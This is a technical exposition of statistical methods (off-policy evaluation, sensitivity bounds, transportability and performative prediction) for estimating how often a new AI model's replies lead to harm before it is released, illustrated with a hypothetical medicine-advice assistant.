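Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, compare three ways to estimate a new policy's results. Write $\pi_0$ for the logging policy and $\pi$ for the candidate's. Each of the $n$ logged exchanges has a context $c_i$, a reply $r_i$ and an outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for harm and 0 for no harm. Let $q(c,r)$ be the true rate of harm when reply $r$ follows context $c$, and $\hat q(c,r)$ a prediction of it. The estimators are

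$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{outcome model:}\quad & \frac1n\sum_{i}\sum_r \pi(r\mid c_i)\,\hat q(c_i,r) \\
\text{inverse propensity weighting:}\quad & \frac1n\sum_{i} w_i\,y_i, \qquad w_i=\frac{\pi(r_i\mid c_i)}{\pi_0(r_i\mid c_i)} \\
\text{doubly robust:}\quad & \frac1n\sum_{i}\Big[\sum_r \pi(r\mid c_i)\,\hat q(c_i,r)+w_i\big(y_i-\hat q(c_i,r_i)\big)\Big]
\end{aligned}
$$

The outcome model predicts how often each reply leads to harm and averages the predictions over the replies the candidate would give. The resulting estimate varies little from sample to sample, but any error in the predictions carries over to it. Those errors tend to be largest where the candidate departs most from the old policy, because the log has the fewest examples there.

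Inverse propensity weighting, also known as importance weighting, needs no predictions. A reply's propensity is the probability with which the logging policy chose it. Averaging a weighted outcome over everything the logging policy might do gives

$$
\sum_c P(c)\sum_r \pi_0(r\mid c)\,\frac{\pi(r\mid c)}{\pi_0(r\mid c)}\,q(c,r)\;=\;\sum_c P(c)\sum_r \pi(r\mid c)\,q(c,r)
$$

The old probabilities cancel, leaving the candidate's rate of harm. This requires overlap ($\pi_0$ must be positive wherever $\pi$ is) and no hidden confounding.

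In a hypothetical example, an assistant receives questions about combining medicines and either answers or refuses. In 10,000 logged requests, the old policy answered 1,000 and refused 9,000. Harm followed 40 of the answers (4%) and also 45 of the refusals (0.5%), because some people who were refused combined the medicines anyway. A new policy would answer 80% of requests. For simplicity, each policy chooses at random, with the same odds for every request.

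The log's average rate of harm is 85 in 10,000, or 0.85%, but it describes a policy that mostly refuses. Each logged answer gets a weight of 0.8/0.1 = 8, and each refusal 0.2/0.9 = 0.222. The estimate for the new policy is

$$
\frac{40\times 8+45\times 0.222}{10{,}000}=\frac{320+10}{10{,}000}=3.3\%
$$

This estimate is almost four times the log's average, but it is less precise than the size of the log would suggest, because 320 of the 330 weighted harms come from only 40 harms in the log. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.3% to 4.3%. A common measure of this loss of precision is the effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$, which is about 1,550 here. The 10,000 logged requests therefore give roughly the same precision as 1,550 requests handled by the new policy.

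The doubly robust estimator starts from the outcome model and uses the weighted log to correct its errors. Suppose the outcome model predicts that 2% of answers lead to harm, when the true rate is 4%. The model alone then gives an estimate of 1.7%. In the log, answers led to harm two percentage points more often than the model predicted. Answers make up a tenth of the logged requests and each has a weight of 8, so the correction adds 2 × 8 × 0.1 = 1.6 points and brings the estimate back to 3.3%.

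Now suppose that the outcome model is right, but someone recorded the old policy's chance of answering as 20% when it was 10%. Weighting alone would give 1.7%. The doubly robust estimate stays at 3.3%, because the predictions match the average outcomes and leave no error for the faulty weights to multiply. The estimate fails only if both parts are wrong:

| Doubly robust estimate | Outcome model right | Outcome model wrong |
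|---|---|---|
| Weights right | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Weights wrong | 3.3% | 2.5% |

Dudík and colleagues show that the bias is a product of the two errors. With $\hat\pi_0$ for the recorded probabilities, it equals the average, over the candidate's replies, of

$$
\Big(1-\frac{\pi_0(r\mid c)}{\hat\pi_0(r\mid c)}\Big)\big(\hat q(c,r)-q(c,r)\big)
$$

In the last cell of the table, the first factor is one half for answers, the second is −2 percentage points, and answers make up 80% of the new policy's replies, so the bias is −0.8 points. Because the factors are multiplied, two small errors produce little bias. If the probabilities are correct to within 10% and the predictions to within one point, the bias is at most 0.1 points.

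The researchers tested the estimators on nine public classification data sets, where the correct class of every item is known. They had a policy guess classes at random, kept only whether each guess was correct, and used those results to estimate the error rate of another classifier. Over 500 repetitions, the outcome model was clearly biased. Weighting alone and the doubly robust estimator were not, and the doubly robust estimates varied less. The researchers knew the exact guessing probabilities, so they did not test what happens when the weights are wrong.

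A developer that logs its own model's replies is in a similar position, because it can know the probability of every reply. For language models, the main problem with weighting is the size of the weights.

### Long conversations and free text

A reply affects what the user says next, so for a conversation of $T$ turns the weight has to cover the whole exchange:

$$
w=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(r_t\mid c_t)}{\pi_0(r_t\mid c_t)}
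$$

The terms for the user's behavior cancel out again, which makes the method attractive. But *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong et al., 2026) notes that the importance weights grow exponentially with the length of the interaction, which makes the estimator impractical for agents that act over many turns.

Suppose each conversation with the medicine assistant contains five requests. A conversation in which the old policy answered all five has a weight of 8 to the fifth power, or 32,768. The old policy does this in one conversation in 100,000, so a log of 10,000 conversations will probably contain no such case. The new policy does it in 33% of conversations, so the estimate will usually leave out a third of what the new policy does. If the log does contain one such conversation and it ends in harm, it adds 328 percentage points to the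 estimated rate of harm. The average squared weight, which largely determines the variance, grows by a factor of 6.4 with each request and reaches about 11,000 after five.

Bottou and colleagues deal with extreme weights by setting them to zero and adding the possible error to the result. If outcomes lie between 0 and $M$, then

$$
\bar Y \;\le\; Y^* \;\le\; \bar Y+M\,(1-\bar W)
$$

where $Y^*$ is the true value for the new policy, $\bar Y$ the part of it that comes from the cases they keep, and $\bar W$ the share of the new policy's behavior that those cases represent. If the log can't represent conversations with five answers, $\bar W$ is at most 0.67, and the harm rate is uncertain by at least 33 points. Bottou and colleagues report this uncertainty separately from ordinary sampling error because the remedy is different. A wide range of this kind calls for a logging policy that tries more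 things, not for more data of the same kind.

Free text makes the problem worse, even in a single turn. The assistant in the example had two possible actions, but a real one can write a vast number of different replies, and two models almost never write the same one. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a new model gives each token of a 300-token reply a probability just 5% lower than the old model did, the weight of that reply is about one five-millionth. Most logged replies then have almost no weight, and the estimate depends on the few that the new model is relatively likely to write.

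*Causal Judge Evaluation* measured the effect using Llama 3.3 70B's replies to 4,961 prompts. It tried to estimate the quality of the same model with different instructions, a deliberately unhelpful version of it, and a larger Llama model. In all three cases, the effective sample size was below 1% of the log. It was only 26% even when the policy being evaluated was the logging model itself with another random seed, although every weight should then have been exactly 1. The paper computed the probabilities by running the stored replies through the model again, and small technical differences evidently distorted them. A developer can avoid this distortion by storing the probabilities when the model writes the reply.

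Smoothing the weights raised the effective sample size above 80%, but the estimates ranked only 47% of policy pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The reason was poor coverage. For the three policies that differed from the logging model, only 19% to 49% of the logged replies were typical of what the new policy would write. Smoothing can't fix this because it only evens out the weights of replies already in the log.

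A simpler method did much better, ranking 94.4% of pairs correctly. Each policy generated new replies, and a cheap automated judge, calibrated against GPT-5's scores, graded them. Adding a doubly robust correction from the log gave 94.1%, so the log did not improve the ranking. The simpler method was in effect replay, with an outcome model in place of a fixed grading instruction.

That result doesn't carry over to harm. GPT-5 can score a new reply immediately, but nobody can find out before release whether that reply would have led someone to take the wrong medicine. An outcome model has to learn about harm from the consequences of the old model's replies and then extrapolate to the new model's. Extrapolation failed in the same experiment, where the calibration learned on ordinary replies overrated the unhelpful policy by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reference scores for a small sample of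 that policy's own replies exposed the error, but no such sample exists for harm to users until the new model is in use.

### What the remedies assume

A developer can make the weights smaller by defining them on something less detailed than the exact text. The medicine example already did so by treating all answers alike. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) describes each decision of a coaching assistant by the tool it used and the style it wrote in, and multiplies a ratio for each to get the weight. The study capped the weight at 50, which affected no more than 0.29% of cases.

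Such an estimate is correct only if replies in the same category have the same average effect under both policies. In the medicine example, 4% is the rate of harm after the *old* model's answers. If the new model gives more detailed answers, its rate could be higher or lower, and the weights would not reflect the difference. The weights in the coaching study also cover one turn at a time, so they do not correct for how earlier choices affect later turns.

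Bottou and colleagues used logs from Bing to estimate the effects of changing the scores that decide which advertisements appear. Users see only the advertisements, never the scores, so the researchers compared how often the old and new systems would display the same set of advertisements, summing over all the scores that would lead to it. In their illustration, the weight for one set is 34/22, or about 1.5. These marginalized weights considerably extended the range of settings for which the Bing data gave useful estimates. They are valid if the scores affect the outcome only through the displayed advertisements. This holds for clicks but not for revenue, because the scores also influence the prices that advertisers pay. For revenue, the researchers had to include the prices of the clicked advertisements in the weight.

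The same idea can shorten the product over turns. If harm in the fifth turn depends only on the reply in that turn, its weight is 8 instead of 32,768. More generally, evaluators can compare how often each policy reaches a given state of the conversation, if the state contains everything from the past that still affects the outcome. But people remember what they have read, so the state may have to be the full transcript, in which case the weight is again the product over all turns.

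*OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) uses embeddings instead of token probabilities, so an outside evaluator could use the method too. Embeddings are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. The method starts with old replies that people have rated and new replies that only an automated judge has scored. It weights the old replies so that, as a group, they lie as close as possible to the new ones. In its simplest form, each new reply's share of the weight goes to the nearest rated reply. The estimate then has the doubly robust form, with these weights used to correct the judge's errors.

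The method's two main assumptions are that every new reply has old replies near it in the embedding space, and that the judge's errors change gradually between similar texts. The second assumption is doubtful for some dangerous mistakes. For example, "take two tablets" and "take ten tablets" may have almost the same embedding, but a judge that assesses the first correctly could miss the danger in the second.

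In tests on Chatbot Arena data, Xiang and colleagues estimated how often people would prefer a model's replies to those of its rivals. With a weighted panel of small language models as the judge, their estimate for GPT-4 was off by 4.9 percentage points on average, compared with 8.6 for the best alternative. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the errors were 1.0 and 6.5 points. When they replaced the embeddings with simple word counts, the ordinary doubly robust estimator beat theirs in one of four comparisons and tied in another. Their theory also implies that if the replies vary along ten independent dimensions, halving one part of the error can take about a thousand times as many ratings. The tests covered single replies and people's preferences, and Xiang and colleagues leave conversations of several turns to future work.

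For those, Liu and colleagues drop the weights and learn a simulator of the agent's environment from logged runs. The agent under test acts and the simulator produces the next observation, until the task ends. They report accurate rankings of agents on several benchmarks, though errors can still build up from step to step. In a causal model, replacing the agent is an intervention that leaves the environment's own mechanism unchanged. This simulator instead adapts the environment to the agent, because it is more likely to produce observations after which the tested agent would be likely to act as the logged agents did. It could therefore rank agents correctly and still misjudge how often each one fails.

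### When an unrecorded factor influenced the choice

So far, the logging policy's choices have depended only on the recorded context and chance. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, stresses that the term "off-policy" means only that one rule produced the data and we want to evaluate another, not that this condition holds. To interpret the result as a causal effect, we also have to rule out hidden confounders.

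Suppose the medicine assistant refused 90% of requests because a router used account history, which nobody stored, to send worrying users to a stricter model. The 1,000 answers then went mainly to people at low risk, so their 4% rate of harm is a poor guide to what would happen if the others got answers too. The new policy would answer most of those others, so the 3.3% estimate is probably too low. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues write out this gap between observed and interventional averages.

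When a hidden factor affects both the treatment and the outcome, we can't tell from the log alone how much the treatment changes the outcome, or even in which direction. *Sharp Bounds on Continuous Treatment Effects under Unobserved Confounding* (Zhang, 2026) gives an example. A hidden factor $u$, with mean 0 and variance 1, sets the treatment to $x=-u/2$. The outcome is $y=-x^2+u^2$ in one system and $y=x^2+\tfrac12u^2$ in another. Since $u=-2x$ in both, every logged record satisfies $y=3x^2$. But if someone sets $x$ independently of $u$, the average outcome is $1-x^2$ in the first system and $x^2+\tfrac12$ in the second. If higher outcomes are better, $x=0$ is the best choice in the first system and the worst in the second.

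To get a useful range, the evaluator has to assume a limit on the hidden factor's influence. A widely used way of stating such a limit is the marginal sensitivity model, which Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, trace to work by Tan in 2006. For the action "answer", written $a$, it requires that

$$
\frac1\Lambda\;\le\;\frac{\pi_0(a\mid c,u)\,/\,\big(1-\pi_0(a\mid c,u)\big)}{\pi_0(a\mid c)\,/\,\big(1-\pi_0(a\mid c)\big)}\;\le\;\Lambda
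$$

The denominator is the odds of an answer given what the log contains, and the numerator is the odds given the hidden factor $u$ as well. If $\Lambda=1$, there is no hidden confounding. In the example, the recorded odds are 1 to 9, so with $\Lambda=2$ the true chance of getting an answer could be from 5% to 18%, depending on the user. By Bayes' rule, $\Lambda=2$ also means that no hidden type of user is more than twice as common among the refused requests as among the answered ones, or vice versa.

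That makes the bounds easy to calculate:

1. Of the answered requests, 4% led to harm. If the assistant had also answered the refused ones, between 2% and 8% of them would have led to harm.
2. Answering every request would therefore cause harm in at least 0.1 × 4% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.2% of cases and at most 0.1 × 4% + 0.9 × 8% = 7.6%.
3. The same reasoning for refusals gives 0.475% to 0.55% if the assistant refused everyone.
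4. The new policy answers 80% of requests, so its rate of harm lies between 0.8 × 2.2% + 0.2 × 0.475% = 1.9% and 0.8 × 7.6% + 0.2 × 0.55% = 6.2%.

These identification bounds treat the logged rates as exact, so sampling error adds further uncertainty. Other values of $\Lambda$ give the following ranges.

| Λ | Harm rate of the new policy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3% |
| 1.5 | 2.3% to 4.7% |
| 2 | 1.9% to 6.2% |
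| 3 | 1.4% to 9.1% |

A company willing to accept 5% could approve the new policy at $\Lambda=1.5$ but not at $\Lambda=2$. If the company is sure that the router refused the riskier users, the lower end of the range for $\Lambda=2$ rises to about 3.3%, but the upper end doesn't change.

The data do not determine $\Lambda$. Jin and colleagues suggest leaving out each recorded variable in turn, measuring how much the estimated odds change, and assuming that the hidden factor has a similar influence. This could be badly wrong for the router, because it acted on the account history, which may matter more than anything in the log. A randomized experiment on the same question is a firmer guide. In a study of job training, Jin and colleagues had bounds from the random assignment of eligibility, and they chose the smallest $\Lambda$ for which the lower bound from the sensitivity model was no higher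 than the experimental lower bound.

Sensitivity models of this kind still need overlap. Zhang's bounds apply even to settings that never occur in the log, but they require a limit on how fast outcomes can change. Suppose a filter scores requests for danger from 0 to 100 and has always blocked those above 60. The harm rate is 1%, and the developer is considering raising the threshold to 80. If each one-point increase can change the harm rate by at most 0.02 percentage points, the rate at 80 lies between 0.6% and 1.4%. The evaluator also has to supply this limit, and the harm rate could easily change faster than it allows if the assistant starts to answer a new kind of question above some threshold.

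The bounds widen quickly over several turns. In the five-turn conversations, suppose the policy being evaluated answers every request, and 1% of the logged conversations in which the assistant answered every request ended in harm. If a hidden factor can influence a single turn with $\Lambda=2$, the worst case multiplies this rate by 0.1 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.9 and the best case by 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, giving a range of 0.55% to 1.9%. If the factor can influence all five turns, the multipliers apply five times, and the range is 0.05% to 25%.

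The number of decisions the hidden factor can affect therefore matters. It can affect only one if the router assigns each user to a model once, at the start, but all of them if the router chooses again for every message. The developer can remove the confounding in future logs by storing whatever the router uses. It could also have the router ignore the account history for a small random share of users and mark them in the log. The developer could then compute an ordinary weighted estimate from their outcomes, but it would be deliberately sending some users with worrying histories to the less cautious model.

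## User populations that differ from the logged one

Off-policy evaluation averages over the contexts in the log, so it estimates how a new policy would perform for the service's existing users. A release can also bring in different users. Transport means extending an estimate from the population that supplied the data to another population.

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, use the example of an experiment in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply in New York, where people are older on average. If people of the same age respond in the same way in both cities, the estimate for New York is an average of the Los Angeles results for each age, weighted by New York's mix of ages:

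$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\,P^*(z)$$

Here $x$ is the treatment, $z$ is age, and the star marks the new population. The kidney stone correction had the same form, but it used the shares $P(z)$ from the population that supplied the data.

Suppose 3% of teenagers and 1% of adults come to harm when a health assistant runs a certain model. If a tenth of the logged users are teenagers, the overall harm rate is 0.1 × 3% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.2%. If half the users in another population are teenagers, it is 0.5 × 3% + 0.5 × 1% = 2.0%. Importance weighting gives the same 2.0% by counting each logged teenager five times and each logged adult 0.56 times.

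A developer that follows up on its users can estimate the rate for each group from its own logs. It can't observe the new mix of users before release, so it has to guess the mix from a survey, a census or a waiting list. Moderate errors in this guess have little effect on the result here. If teenagers make up between 30% and 60% of the users, the overall rate is between 1.6% and 2.2%.

### Where the formula fails

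The formula assumes that the rate within each group stays the same. But the teenagers in the log may be unusual, for example because they found a service meant for adults and had a parent's help using it. If 5% of the teenagers who arrive later are harmed, the rate in the evenly mixed population is 3.0% instead of 2.0%, and the developer could not detect this from the log.

The formula can also fail because the log omits a relevant trait. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine that the researchers in Los Angeles recorded language skills but not age. For the health assistant, suppose the log shows only whether people write informally. All the teenagers do, as do a third of the adults. Informal writers have a harm rate of 1.5%, and the others 1%. In a new population, two thirds of the users write informally. This could be because half are teenagers or because informal writing has become more common among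 adults.

| | Logged users | New users, more teenagers | New users, more informal adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teenagers | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| Informal writers | 40% | 67% | 67% |
| Estimate based on writing style | 1.2% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| True harm rate | 1.2% | 2.0% | 1.2% |

The two new populations look identical in the data, so the formula gives the same wrong estimate for both. In the last column, the developer should have kept the original 1.2%.

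The most serious case is a group that doesn't appear in the data, like the teenagers missing from the health company's records. *Transportability without positivity* (2023) compares three responses: leave the group out of the target population, ignore the trait that distinguishes it, or fill the gap with a simulation. Ignoring age would mean assuming that teenagers fare as adults do. Simulation worked well in the paper's tests unless its settings were grossly wrong, but simulated teenagers would have to be based partly on data about real ones. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) found that a simulated user trained on one collection of chats can be among the best on several other collections and the worst on another.

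Leaving the group out is the most cautious response. *Mapping the local effectiveness of mass drug administration for malaria* (2026) did this when it extended the results of a trial in Senegal to other parts of the country. It included only 129 of the 433 communes, because the rest did not use the same standard preventive treatment or were more densely populated than the trial site. A developer doing the same would publish an estimate for adults and make no claim about teenagers.

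### Selection diagrams

The data can't show which of the two informal populations the developer is facing, so the developer has to choose the formula using knowledge of what changed. Pearl and Bareinboim express this knowledge in a selection diagram, which is an ordinary causal diagram, with an arrow from each cause to its effect, plus some extra nodes. For every variable whose mechanism might differ between the populations, the analyst adds a node $S$ with an arrow pointing to that variable. Leaving out such an arrow means assuming that the mechanism is the same in both populations.

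To decide whether the formula applies, the analyst deletes the arrows into the treatment, because an intervention overrides its usual causes. If the recorded traits $z$ then block every path from $S$ to the outcome, the effects within each group carry over, and the developer can reweight them. In the example, age affects both writing style and harm:

- **The ages differ.** $S$ points to age, and the path runs from $S$ through age to harm. Age blocks this path but writing style does not, so the developer needs to know people's ages.
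- **Writing habits differ.** $S$ points to writing style, which has no effect on harm. The old overall rate still holds. Reweighting by writing style would introduce an error, because an informal writer in the new population is more likely to be an adult.
- **The effect of advice differs.** $S$ points directly to harm. No recorded trait can block this path, so the formula does not apply.

The do-calculus, a set of calculation rules, extends this test to more complicated diagrams. Bareinboim and Pearl proved that if these rules can't produce a formula for a causal effect, no formula exists without further assumptions.

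A careful analyst moving from adults to teenagers would add $S$ arrows to almost every variable. Teenagers may describe symptoms differently, react differently to advice, and be harmed by doses that are safe for adults. Only the mechanism that turns messages into replies is certain to stay the same, because it belongs to the candidate model. Pearl and Bareinboim point out that no information can be transferred if every variable has an $S$ arrow. They also explain that researchers seldom draw such diagrams because stating an assumption invites criticism, so they discuss threats to validity publicly but keep their assumptions private.

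Reweighting has performed poorly even when the populations are fairly similar. *Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) used 680 studies at 65 sites, from two projects in which laboratories repeated the same social science experiments. It predicted the result at one site from the result at another, adjusting for traits such as age, gender, education, income and political ideology. The 95% prediction intervals contained the actual result less than 95% of the time. Sometimes they did worse than unadjusted intervals, because the method underestimated the remaining uncertainty.

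In the same data, the unexplained difference between two sites, measured in standard deviations, was usually no larger than the typical difference in recorded traits. Widening the intervals by this amount made them reliable. A developer with data on the new users' traits could calculate this allowance before release, but for rare harms it would be large relative to the harm rate. A predicted harm rate of 1% has a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, so if the populations differ by 0.2 standard deviations on a typical trait, the allowance is 2 points and the true rate could be 3%. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler warn that the pattern may not hold when recruitment changes, for example from university students to middle-aged people. Letting teenagers use a service previously limited to adults would be a similar change.

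### Bounds when transport is not possible

If the data include no teenagers and we assume nothing about them, their harm rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. If the harm rate for adults is 1% and the two groups are the same size, the overall rate would be between 0.5% and 50.5%. To get useful bounds, the evaluator has to assume a limit on how much the populations can differ.

One such limit resembles the $\Lambda$ used for hidden confounding. *Combining BART and Principal Stratification to estimate the effect of intermediate variables* (2024), a study of family planning and employment, assumes that the share of people with a given unrecorded trait differs by at most a factor of $\Gamma$ between the new population and similar people in the data. The study's estimated effects stayed clearly above zero up to a $\Gamma$ of about 2 in Nigeria and 1.4 in Senegal. If the health assistant's log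 includes teenagers with a harm rate of 3%, $\Gamma=2$ allows a rate of 1.5% to 6% for the new teenagers. If the adults' rate is unchanged, the overall rate in the evenly mixed population is between 1.25% and 3.5%. The method needs an observed rate, so it can't be used for a group missing from the log.

*Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) derives bounds on the error rate in a new population from a selection diagram. The method searches through causal models that reproduce the data from the known populations and use the same mechanism in the known and new populations wherever the diagram has no $S$ arrow. The upper bound is the highest error rate the search finds.

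An artificial example shows why they look for the worst case instead of trusting past performance. Three classifiers predict the same outcome in two known populations and a new one:

| Information used | Error in population 1 | Error in population 2 | Error in the new population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes of the outcome and an unstable signal | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| Causes of the outcome only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
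| A stable effect of the outcome | 3% | 5% | 4% |

The first classifier is nearly perfect in both known populations but almost useless in the new one, because the signal it relies on is mostly noise there. A developer that tested only on the known populations would probably have chosen it.

Deployment sites can differ as well as users. *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* (Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong, 2026) studies effects that depend on local conditions shared by everyone at a site. In a hypothetical example adapted from the paper, an assistant runs in two countries. In country A, seeing a doctor is cheap and the assistant gives full answers. In country B, seeing a doctor is expensive and the assistant runs in a messaging app that allows only short answers. The harm rate is 1.2 percentage points higher in B. The company plans to enter a third country, where seeing a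 doctor is expensive and the assistant will give full answers.

If the effects of the two conditions add up, any split of the 1.2 points between them fits the data. If the company also assumes that neither condition can change the rate by more than 1 point, the rate in the new country is between 0.2 and 1.0 points above the rate in A. A million more users in A and B would not narrow this range, but data from another country might. In their main application, Boyarsky and colleagues use small-loan experiments in six countries to predict the effect of such loans in Bosnia. Their model has nine terms for local conditions, but six countries provide only five independent comparisons. A company that has launched in only a handful of countries also has too few comparisons.

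Even wide bounds can rule out an option if its best case is worse than another option's worst case. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) uses bounds obtained from other environments to remove such options before a system starts learning by trial and error.

The logs from the old population may also have hidden confounders. *Efficient Generalization and Transportation* (2023) gives bounds for the case where the evaluator can put limits on both the hidden confounding and the difference between populations. Even with no confounding, modest differences between populations can reverse a comparison. Suppose the new model appears to lower the harm rate by 1 point in the logged population. That advantage would disappear if the new model's rate were half a point higher in the new population and the old model's rate half a point lower, and larger differences in the same directions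 would reverse it.

Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, instead try to identify the exact answer by combining data sources that can't provide it alone. For example, one data set might show what teenagers do after receiving certain advice, and another what happens to teenagers who do those things. To deal with hidden confounders, the method needs extra variables, such as an instrument, which affects the action and influences the outcome only through that action. The router that ignores account history for a random share of users would provide one. Liao and colleagues then calculate each policy's worst-case value given the remaining statistical uncertainty, and choose the policy with the highest. This worst case covers only that uncertainty, so the true value could be even lower if the sources don't share the right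 mechanisms with the target population.

### When the release itself changes the population

Releasing a new model can also change how existing users behave. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*. They randomly assigned 1,893 people to DALL-E 2, the more capable DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 rewrote their prompts. Each participant had at least ten attempts to reproduce a picture by describing it to the image generator.

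People with DALL-E 3 produced closer copies than people with DALL-E 2. Running the DALL-E 2 users' descriptions through DALL-E 3 produced 51% of the improvement. The other 49% came from people writing different descriptions for the better model. Having GPT-4 rewrite the descriptions erased 58% of the improvement.

This effect is much larger than the small prefix shift between related GPT models in OpenAI's replay study. The two image generators were further apart in ability, and participants could see the result of every attempt and earn a bonus for a close copy. Still, replaying old prompts would have missed half the gain from the new model. Replay could miss harm in the same way if people learn to get dangerous help that the old model couldn't give.

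Researchers study such feedback under the name performative prediction, a field that, according to *Performative Prediction* (2023), began with a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues. Its central idea is that the distribution of the data depends on the model in use. If $\theta$ stands for the model's settings and $D(\theta)$ for the distribution of cases that arises when it is in use, the expected loss after release is

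$$\text{performative risk}(\theta)=E_{Z\sim D(\theta)}\big[\ell(Z;\theta)\big]$$

where $\ell$ measures the loss on a case $Z$. Tests before release, including replay, use cases from $D(\theta_{\text{old}})$ instead of $D(\theta_{\text{new}})$.

Many methods in this field estimate $D$ from a series of deployments. *Trust-Region Optimization for Performative Prediction without Response Modeling* (2026) doesn't model people's reactions, but it still deploys slightly different versions and compares the results. Past releases could provide some of this information. However, *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) stresses that seasons, policies and markets also change the data, so a developer can't attribute every difference between two releases' data to the models.

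### Measuring reactions before the outcomes

When a model affects people mainly by influencing a decision, a developer can measure the decision without waiting for its consequences. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024), in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, analyze software that gives a professional a prediction, such as a patient's risk of dying. They treat deployment as a causal domain shift, meaning that switching the software on changes one mechanism and thereby creates a new population. Let $D=1$ if the software is in use and $D=0$ if not, and let $\Theta$ be its settings. They define two effects on an outcome $Y$:

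$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{deployment effect:}\quad & E[Y\mid do(D=1,\Theta=\theta)]-E[Y\mid do(D=0)]\\
\text{retraining effect:}\quad & E[Y\mid do(D=1,\Theta=\theta_{\text{new}})]-E[Y\mid do(D=1,\Theta=\theta_{\text{old}})]
\end{aligned}
$$

In a simulated example by Boeken and colleagues, about half of the cases end badly when no model is used. A model trained on these cases warns of high risk, professionals act on the warnings, and the share falls to about 1 in 33. The developers then retrain the model on the new data. Because the people it warned about mostly did well, the new model rates them as low risk and stops warning about them. Bad outcomes return to about half. Boeken and colleagues estimated a deployment effect of −0.47 for the first model and a retraining effect of +0.47 for the second, so the developers could have rejected the second model before using it.

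To calculate these effects in advance, the developer needs more than past cases and outcomes, which Boeken and colleagues prove are not enough on their own. It also needs what they call a domain pivot. This is a set of recorded variables, $X$ and $Z$, such that once they are known, the outcome no longer depends on which model was in use. Often $X$ describes the case and $Z$ is the action that someone takes. The expected outcome under the new model is then

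$$E[Y\mid X,do(\text{new})]=\sum_z E[Y\mid X,Z=z,do(\text{old})]\;P(Z=z\mid X,do(\text{new}))$$

The developer can estimate the consequences of each action from the old data, and only has to find out how often people would take each action with the new model. In a hospital, for example, one doctor could see the new model's prediction and record a treatment plan, while a second doctor who hasn't seen the prediction treats the patient.

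A health company could show the candidate's replies to people with a certain complaint and ask what they would do. Suppose 30% of users put off seeing a doctor under the old model. Of those who waited, 4% came to harm, compared with 0.5% of those who went, so the overall harm rate was 0.3 × 4% + 0.7 × 0.5% = 1.55%. If only 10% say they would wait after reading the candidate's reply, the estimated harm rate is 0.1 × 4% + 0.9 × 0.5% = 0.85%, a retraining effect of −0.7 percentage points.

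This estimate assumes that people do what they say they would and that waiting is equally dangerous under both models. If the candidate persuades everyone except the most stubborn and seriously ill to see a doctor, more than 4% of those who still wait may come to harm. Boeken and colleagues say that the developer should then record whatever influences both the decision and the outcome. But nobody can test before release whether the record is complete, because the test would need outcomes under the candidate. The old data must also include every action that people would take with the candidate.

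The causal model assumes that the software can affect what happens to people, but not who they are or what they ask, so it doesn't cover new uses. If people start asking the assistant to interpret X-rays, for example, the company has no logged outcomes for those requests to base an estimate on, and a survey of current users may not reveal the new use.

### What an earlier trial implies about a new model

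A company that has run a randomized trial can use it to bound the effect of deploying a model that was not in the trial. In *Just Trial Once*, Chen and Oberst (2025) consider models that alert doctors to patients in danger. The trial randomly assigns each hospital to one of several models or to none.

Such models don't choose their alerts at random, so some kinds of patients may never have triggered an alert in the trial. The same alert can also have different effects, because doctors pay more attention to a model they trust. Chen and Oberst assume that a model affects patients only through its output and its overall performance, expressed as a single number such as accuracy. They add three further assumptions:

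- With the same output, a better-performing model never leads to a worse outcome. They call this performance monotonicity.
- One output, such as giving no alert, is neutral. Its effect doesn't depend on how well the model performs.
- Outcomes have a known minimum and maximum, such as 0 for death and 1 for survival.

The method matches each kind of patient to a model in the trial that gave the same output as the new model would. If the output is neutral, the outcomes of patients in that part of the trial show what to expect under the new model. If it is an alert, survival under a less accurate model gives a lower bound, survival under a more accurate model gives an upper bound, and survival under an equally accurate model gives the exact value. If no model in the trial matches, the bounds are the minimum and maximum possible values.

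Chen and Oberst simulate four equally large groups of patients, here called A to D. Group A is the most likely to fall ill, but alerts about these patients do little good. A possible reason is that doctors are already watching them. The probabilities in the simulation give the following results, ignoring sampling error:

| Model | Alerts for | Accuracy | True survival | Bounds from the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
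| No alerts (in trial) | none | 32.5% | 30.0% | |
| Trial model 1 | B | 42.5% | 43.6% | |
| Trial model 2 | C, D | 37.5% | 56.9% | |
| New model 1 | B, C, D | 47.5% | 71.1% | 70.4% to 82.5% |
| New model 2 | A, B | 62.5% | 48.1% | 36.1% to 62.5% |

New model 2 is the most accurate, but the bounds show that new model 1 saves more patients. The lower bound on survival for new model 1 is higher than the upper bound for new model 2 and higher than survival under any model in the trial. The range for new model 2 is wide mainly because no patient in group A received an alert during the trial.

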